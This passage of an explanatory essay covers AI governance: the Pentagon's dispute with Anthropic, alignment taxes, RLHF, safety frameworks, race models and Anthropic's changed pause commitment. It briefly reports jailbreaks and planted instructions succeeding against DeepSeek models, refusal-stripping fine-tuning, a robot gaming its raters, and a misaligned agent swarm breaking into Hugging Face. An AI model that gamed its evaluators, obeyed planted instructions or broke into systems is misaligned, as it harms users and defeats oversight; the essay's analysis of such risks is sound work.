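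That argument fully justifies buying from somebody else. It less obviously justifies declaring the company a security risk, which also affects what the Pentagon's other contractors may use. The government did this twice, and the dispute reached two courts. A federal court in California ruled on one of the designations.

The other designation rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

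On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the decision conflicts with the California court's ruling, and that Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

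The September ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take up the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number of cases to predict from.

The two sides may disagree less about autonomous weapons than the lawsuit suggests. In November Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that the agreement concerns "major military actions", so it may permit weapons that Anthropic's contract ruled out. The agreement still means that the government accepts some limit of this kind, though it would not accept one set by a private company.

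The Pentagon doesn't quite fit the definition of an outside actor, because Anthropic built the model in question, but it had the same effect as one. Making Claude perfectly reliable would not have affected the dispute, and the Pentagon could still look for a supplier with fewer conditions. The penalty also gives other companies a reason not to set such conditions.

This complicates the conclusion that the remaining risk depends on governing the outside actors. A national government is the obvious body to govern them, but in this case one part of a government punished a developer for keeping a restriction while another part, CAISI, was measuring how dangerous other companies' models had become. A government may enforce safety rules on companies effectively and still exempt its own armed forces. If so, the actor with the largest budget and the most dangerous uses for AI would be the last to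 come under national law.

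## Do safety methods spread to other developers?

If most safety methods had a net benefit for the developers using them, the four careless developers in the example would copy the six careful ones out of self-interest, and the case for governing them would be much weaker. How often developers adopt safety methods for this reason depends largely on the safety tax.

### What safety costs

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, breaks the cost into parts. A *performance tax* is the ability that a model loses by becoming safer. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing power needed to win that ability back. Suppose the safer model matches the original only if it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, it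 writes three extra answers on that tenth and the tax is 30%. (Leike's post has 40%, because it also counts the first answer, which the original model would have had to write anyway.)

A *development tax* is the cost of researchers, human raters and computing power. Leike roughly guesses that for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that follows instructions, it was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of this cost does not grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the total for more expensive models. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before release. The work took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but later about three because the company could reuse its code and data. Leike warned that such savings would end once models became too capable for the old techniques.

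Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. A company that uses AI for its own alignment research can tolerate a much higher tax. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11%.

A purely self-interested developer will adopt a method when

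b + sH > c,

where c is the method's cost, b is the value it adds to the product, H is the expected harm it prevents, and s is the share of that harm that would fall on the developer. For a catastrophe s is tiny, as in Krueger's example of the developer who risks everyone's lives for a billion dollars. So the decision depends mostly on whether b is larger than c.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, distinguishes two responses to the tax in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). People can get developers to accept it, by persuading them one at a time or helping them to agree with each other. Researchers can also reduce it, by designing algorithms that are easier to align or finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use.

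The tax can even be negative if b exceeds c and the safer model is also the better product. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) defends this possibility against an older view that the best possible outcome is no tax.

### Training from human feedback

The best example of a negative tax is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They wanted to train AI on goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do one from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

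The choices train a *reward model*, which gives each output a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

with the same S-shaped curve σ that CAISI used to compare models. The AI then learns by trial and error to produce outputs with high scores. For language models, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a model that pursues the score alone tends to find outputs that fool the reward model.

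GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 given extra training with human feedback, would answer the question. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the extra training took under 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Scores on some tests of question answering and translation fell at first, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss.

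OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 the following year, and DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, had a training stage that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford reduced the computation needed by training a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or trial and error.

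Refusals spread along with RLHF, since a developer can tell raters to prefer an answer that declines a dangerous request. But RLHF trains a model to do whatever the raters reward. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Another developer can therefore copy the procedure and leave out the refusals.

RLHF also left the harder part of the original problem unsolved. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people rating it. Leike expected developers to need AI's help judging work too difficult for people to evaluate, and noted that the tools for this were still in development. Competitors did not need to wait for those tools, because ordinary RLHF already gave them a product they could sell.

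Critics object that RLHF made AI more dangerous by making it useful. It helped turn an awkward research tool into ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. Critch makes this complaint about alignment research in general, and RLHF is the strongest example. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that other techniques would soon have made the models useful anyway, and that holding RLHF back would have led to a more abrupt jump later. He has some evidence, since in 2021 Google researchers had already taught a model to follow instructions by training it on existing datasets rewritten as instructions. Nobody knows how much later the boom would have come without RLHF.

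If ten developers each pose a 2% risk, a method that halves the risk and spreads to all ten lowers the total from 18.3% to 9.6%. But if the method is so profitable that ten more developers enter the field, each with a 1% risk, the total rises back to 18.2%. A method with a negative tax is especially likely to have this effect, because the profits that lead developers to copy it also attract new ones.

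### What companies promised at Seoul

Written commitments have spread less widely than RLHF. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a *safety framework*, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does if it finds them. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, announced that in extreme cases the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. Four more companies signed later.

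*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, counted twelve published frameworks in March and still counted twelve when it was updated in December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.AI. These include all three Chinese signatories. IBM and Samsung had published documents, but IBM's didn't set out how the company would manage severe risks, and Samsung's was about AI that runs on devices.

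In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed commitments on safety teams and testing from a Chinese industry alliance. The most detailed Chinese framework came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, which published it in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. So the idea of a framework has reached China, although the country's leading commercial developers have been slow to write their own.

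The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of what companies actually do. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies against fixed standards in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the six areas.

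| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.AI | D− | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud did much better on "current harms" (safety benchmark scores, protections in the product and the company's record of incidents) than on "risk assessment" (tests for dangerous abilities). The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. The gap between the two categories is roughly what the inequality predicts. Customers notice when a chatbot behaves badly, but most will never know whether its maker tested its ability to help make biological weapons.

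The grades should be read with some caution. The index relies mostly on what companies publish, so an F may partly reflect secrecy. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and companies get credit for answering it and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Some of the reviewers, including Krueger, are well known for their concern about catastrophic AI. Still, the finding that DeepSeek, Z.AI, Alibaba and Mistral have published no framework doesn't depend on judgement.

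### Safeguards that users can remove

A developer can also adopt a version of a safeguard that barely works. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek had copied the practice of training models to refuse, but its models were less resistant to attack. The safeguards on the newer Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attacking a simulated network, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to DeepSeek or to 2025.

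Better refusals would only partly help, because these are open-weight models. Refusal is a trained behavior, so anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training. Even training for an innocent purpose can weaken it. The original developer can't withdraw a model once it is published.

Several groups have tried to make safeguards that survive hostile training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks during training and adjusted the model until the attacks no longer restored the harmful ability. Their models withstood thousands of steps of hostile training. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat this defence and another. They warned that such protections are very easy to overestimate.

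A more promising approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences could withstand. Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability in other subjects and added less than 1% to the computation required.

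That is a very small burden, and at least one large company, OpenAI, has accepted it. It filtered some material on biological and other mass-casualty weapons out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. But filtering has limits. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. The models were also small, and nobody can filter the training data of a model that is already public. Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, one of the main things customers pay for.

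### Locks for a rival's weapons

AI companies mostly learn from competitors who would rather keep their methods private. Governments, by contrast, have sometimes wanted a rival to copy their methods. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when states share nuclear safety technology with their adversaries.

In December 1960, members of the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe. They found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. Engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, were working on *permissive action links*, locks that keep a weapon from detonating without the right code. Some military commanders feared that this safety measure would reduce the weapons' performance, because the locks might fail in a war. President Kennedy ordered the locks for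 American weapons in Europe in June 1962.

An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the US government also had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the devices in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks. It is hard to tell how much the speech contributed, because Soviet leaders had strong reasons of their own to fear an unauthorised launch.

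But when Chinese scientists asked for American help with such locks in the 1990s, the US government refused. Ding argues that the difficulty of sharing a safety technology depends heavily on how complicated it is. A speech can convey the basic idea of a coded lock, but sharing a sophisticated system requires engineers on both sides to work together closely, which takes trust and may reveal how the weapons work. American and Russian laboratories cooperated in this way on nuclear security in the 1990s, after their scientists had got to know one another.

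RLHF spread through published papers because its central idea is simple and a competent team can work out the rest. But a detailed description of the filters a company uses to detect attempted misuse would help people evade them. A careful company may therefore be unwilling to share its own filters, even if it sincerely wants its rivals to have good ones.

### Where a rule is needed

Developers seem to adopt methods that make a model more useful or save them from embarrassment without a rule requiring it. They copied RLHF within a few years, and most also train their models to refuse at least some requests. Data filtering for biology could spread too, since it costs little. But it adds almost nothing to the product, so unconvinced developers may need a rule. A modest one might be enough, because they would lose little by complying.

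Safety methods spread less readily when they take money or time and customers don't notice the result. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. The companies with the best grades had these gaps too, which suggests that concern about safety doesn't lead a developer to adopt every such method.

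The index also contains signs that regulation influences developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The reviewers attributed Z.AI's and Alibaba's grades for frameworks and governance largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. But a framework written to meet a deadline may not change what a developer does, and many of the published ones lack measurable thresholds or independent audits.

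The most expensive safety measure is holding back a model that turns out to be too dangerous. The developer earns no revenue from it, and a competitor may release a similar model a few months later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some promise to pause in such a case, and all four have since weakened or dropped it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

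## Why do developers who see the danger still cut safety?

The companies that weakened their promises to pause don't deny that AI is dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He was thinking of the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Seven months earlier, his company had withdrawn a commitment to stop training models it couldn't make safe.

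Competition is the usual explanation. A developer that expects to lose if it is careful may prefer to be less careful and win, even if it fully understands the risk.

### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

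Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A safe win is worth e more to it than a rival's safe win, and wins are safe with probability s, so it can expect to gain εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting safety while the gain exceeds the cost, and they stop when

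se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = e = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions matter. Each team therefore risks less by cutting a corner, even though it fears a disaster as much as before. Extra rivals don't increase the reward for cutting a corner, since ε/μ doesn't contain n, the number of teams.

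### Why knowing more can raise the risk

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. With μ = e = 1 this is x/n. The strongest possible team then takes exactly the precautions that it would have taken in ignorance, and every weaker team takes fewer, because a team that knows it is weak has little other hope of winning. The risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

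If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up. Let its lead be Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The leader can therefore keep

s = Δ/e

without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% risk of disaster. The average lead is a third for two teams and a sixth for five, so the overall risks are again 67% and 83%.

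Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was the safest condition, and that which of the other two was safer depended on enmity and on how much skill mattered. AI companies are closer to the public case because they can test each other's released models, although they know less about the unreleased ones. In late 2025, the three leading American models were nearly level. Secrecy wouldn't be a simple remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it can also prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

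### Adding a safety tax

In the 2013 model a unit of safety always costs a unit of score. The following extension, which is not in the original paper, lets that price vary. Let k be the safety tax, so that the score is c − ks. Lowering safety by ε now raises a team's chance of winning by only kε/μ, and the same steps lead to

s = μ/(ken),

with the same maximum of 1. For five teams with μ = e = 1, a tax of k = 0.5 cuts the risk from 80% to 60%, and k = 0.2 removes it. Technical research lowers k. Governance can lower e, for example by sharing the benefits of success, or n, by merging projects. In this formula the three are interchangeable, and halving any one of them does as much good as halving another.

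The table extends the calculation to teams that know more, with μ = 1 throughout.

| Change to the race | Nobody knows capabilities | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five teams, k = 1, e = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Halve the safety tax | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Halve the enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams instead of five | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Cut the safety tax to a fifth | 0% | 17% | 39% |

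Lowering the safety tax reduces the risk in every column, but eliminates it only when teams have no information about capabilities. When capabilities are public, a leader with a small enough lead still has to give up some safety to stay ahead. As with RLHF, new entrants can cancel the benefit. With half the tax but ten teams, the risk in the first column is 80% again.

Nobody has measured k for a real company. One of the few public figures for a safeguard's overhead comes from OpenAI, which tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead at about 20% in computing power. OpenAI accepted this even though it is twice the performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

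### Teams that don't believe in the danger

The model's most important omission is disbelief in the danger. All its teams know the true risk and want to avoid a disaster. If one of two teams instead thought the danger was imaginary, it would take no precautions, and under the model's rules its victory would be certain to cause a disaster.

With μ = e = k = 1, the careful team's best response is to lower its own safety from a half to a third, because beating its rival now matters more. It still wins only two races in nine, and the total risk rises from 50% to 93%.

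Research helps much less here. At k = 0.2, the careful team can take full precautions, but it wins only 32% of the time, leaving a 68% risk. Even if precautions didn't reduce a team's chance of winning, the risk would still be 50% unless the doubter adopted them too. Convincing the doubter would eliminate the risk at k = 0.2. These numbers are extreme because a lack of precautions makes disaster certain in the model. But they show how one unconvinced competitor can limit the benefit of research that makes safety less of a disadvantage, and can also lead a convinced competitor to act less safely.

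The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, in which teams choose their precautions only once. Real developers release one AI system after another and can become more careful when something goes wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues suggested extending the model to include uncertain capabilities, differing levels of enmity between teams, and gradual change.

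### When developers spend the safety they gain

In the extended race model, better safety methods can never increase the risk, because a team's capability is fixed and it chooses only its precautions. But a real company can respond to a safer design by building something more powerful, which is Casper's worry about the Jevons paradox. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Robert Trager and colleagues have studied how faster or riskier development can offset safety advances.

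An invented example shows how large the offset might be. A developer chooses a capability x, and earns x if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. The probability of a disaster is ax, where a is the danger per unit of capability. The developer's expected payoff is x(1 − ax), which is highest at x = 1/(2a). The risk is then 50%, whatever the value of a. If researchers halve the danger per unit, the developer doubles the capability and the risk stays at 50%.

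Now suppose that capability also costs money, so that the payoff is x(1 − ax) − cx². With a = c = 1, the risk is 25%. Halving a would cut the risk to 12.5% if the developer didn't react, but the developer builds a system that is a third more capable, so the risk falls only to about 17%. The more the developer is limited by money or chips rather than by fear of an accident, the smaller the offset, so its size is an empirical question, which has no good answer for AI yet.

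A delay can lose much of its effect for a similar reason. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that his group's forecasting model suggested the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Anthropic mainly wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and the six weeks may be worth having for that alone.

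### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, even though both would do better if both cooperated. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this structure whenever its payoffs meet those two conditions. He also notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races in 1978 both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect if it expects the other to defect.

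The difference matters for governance because both sides in a one-off prisoner's dilemma will break an agreement unless someone enforces it, whereas in a stag hunt the agreement can hold without enforcement once each side trusts the other.

The values in the race model can show which game applies. Suppose two equally able developers can each restrain themselves or race. A restrained developer's AI is always safe, and a racing developer's AI causes a disaster with probability d. If only one developer races, it wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one developer's expected payoff when e = 0.5 and d = 0.3.

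| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Developer races | 0.70 | 0.53 |

This is a stag hunt, because the best choice is always to do what the rival does. If d were only 0.2, racing against a restrained rival would pay 0.80, which beats 0.75, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. In general it is a stag hunt when

d > e/2.

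Which game developers are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is and how much they would mind losing. Two companies that fear AI and can tolerate each other's success may be in a stag hunt. A company that doubts the danger is not in one. Nor are two governments that each regard the other's victory as a catastrophe, unless they think racing is more likely than not to end in disaster.

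Even in a stag hunt, both developers may end up racing. With the payoffs in the table, a developer should restrain itself only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. If racing carried a 50% risk, being 33% sure would be enough. Clear evidence of danger would therefore reduce the trust needed, but evidence about AI is rarely clear. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) compares the problem to experiments in which players had to contribute enough money between them to avert a climate catastrophe. When players didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

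Both leading American companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Amodei argued in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without eroding their commercial advantage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs", backed by governments. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same appeals, since they would also prefer joint restraint to a race. The two cases would look different only when a company trusted its rivals to keep an agreement and could profit by breaking it.

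### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have made allowances for competition in their own safety frameworks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. When it announced the current version in April 2025, OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but its *Path to Astra* still used the framework to judge a new model on 1 September.

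Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The strictest apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will maintain this delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant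 effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against careless rivals. In the race model with public information, risk is highest in such a race because the leader's safety is proportional to its lead. Anthropic leaves itself free to pause in that case and says it would strongly consider doing so.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

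Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be much firmer. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions, dating back to September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing if it reached a level without the matching protections. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

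Anthropic's central reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", and the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns. Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to *Business Insider*, also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

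Anthropic's announcement (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. The company wrote that its capability levels were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the results came in. It might also later need some protections that no single company could provide. The think tank RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined its future levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

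The change angered people who had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. They also asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. This is a strong objection if the race is a stag hunt, where a commitment is valuable mainly because it makes others more confident that restraint will be mutual.

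Anthropic had made its standards depend on rivals before the February revision. Mengesha notes that an earlier version let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He calls this a relaxation of commitments, although he approves of publishing in advance how a company will respond to others.

### Does competition explain the change or excuse it?

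Both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed major training runs within nine months of the revision, which suggests that competition does not make pausing impossible. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

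Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that safety is profitable, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. It does show that a short pause need not frighten shareholders. A year-long pause, which the old policy could have required, might frighten them.

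Some of Anthropic's reasons would apply even without rivals. A company with no competitors would still have had ambiguous biology tests, though it could have waited for better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, which is an argument about competition. But he also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, and he would presumably still think so if every rival agreed to stop.

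Amodei defends staying in the race by arguing that a careful company can change how the others behave. He tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the model's terms, a company that attracts better staff by being careful faces a lower safety tax. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to its own within months.

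Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead this other race, and that it draws rivals into both. The race model partly supports his objection. A careful company that catches up with the leader shrinks the leader's margin, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company.

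Competition therefore seems to explain part of the revision. It gave Anthropic a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause regardless of what others did. It doesn't explain why the company made no firm commitment to a shorter pause, given that it turned out to be able to manage six weeks.

Amodei's latest proposal roughly indicates how much he attributes to competition. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. Lifland projects that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the shorter one by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. A company that merely used its rivals as an excuse would have little reason to ask for a rule that binds every developer, unless it expected the rule to fail or to hurt its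 rivals more.

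## Can safe AI protect people from someone else's unsafe AI?

A careful developer's AI might also protect people from other developers' unsafe AI. It could repair the software that a dangerous AI would attack, or help to contain an outbreak. In the example of ten developers, perfect methods at six of them still left a total risk of 7.8%, because the other four ignored the results. If the six could also block half of the catastrophes that the four would otherwise cause, the total would fall to 3.9%. Blocking 90% would lower it to 0.8%, and the four wouldn't have to agree to anything. If this protection were good enough, AI safety would become a best-shot problem, and research by the leaders might suffice.

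How well safe AI can protect people from unsafe AI depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources needed to do a given amount of damage with those needed to prevent it. The balance varies by type of attack.

### Software attacks

Software offers the best evidence because attackers and defenders both already use AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to release publicly, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations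 would join.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised the company for withholding details.

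By November, Anthropic's list had grown to 37,966 possible flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German technology site, notes that Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patched flaws, including those that maintainers fixed without answering the report. That is only about an eighth of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, undercounts the fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), listing only 217, just 15 more than in September.

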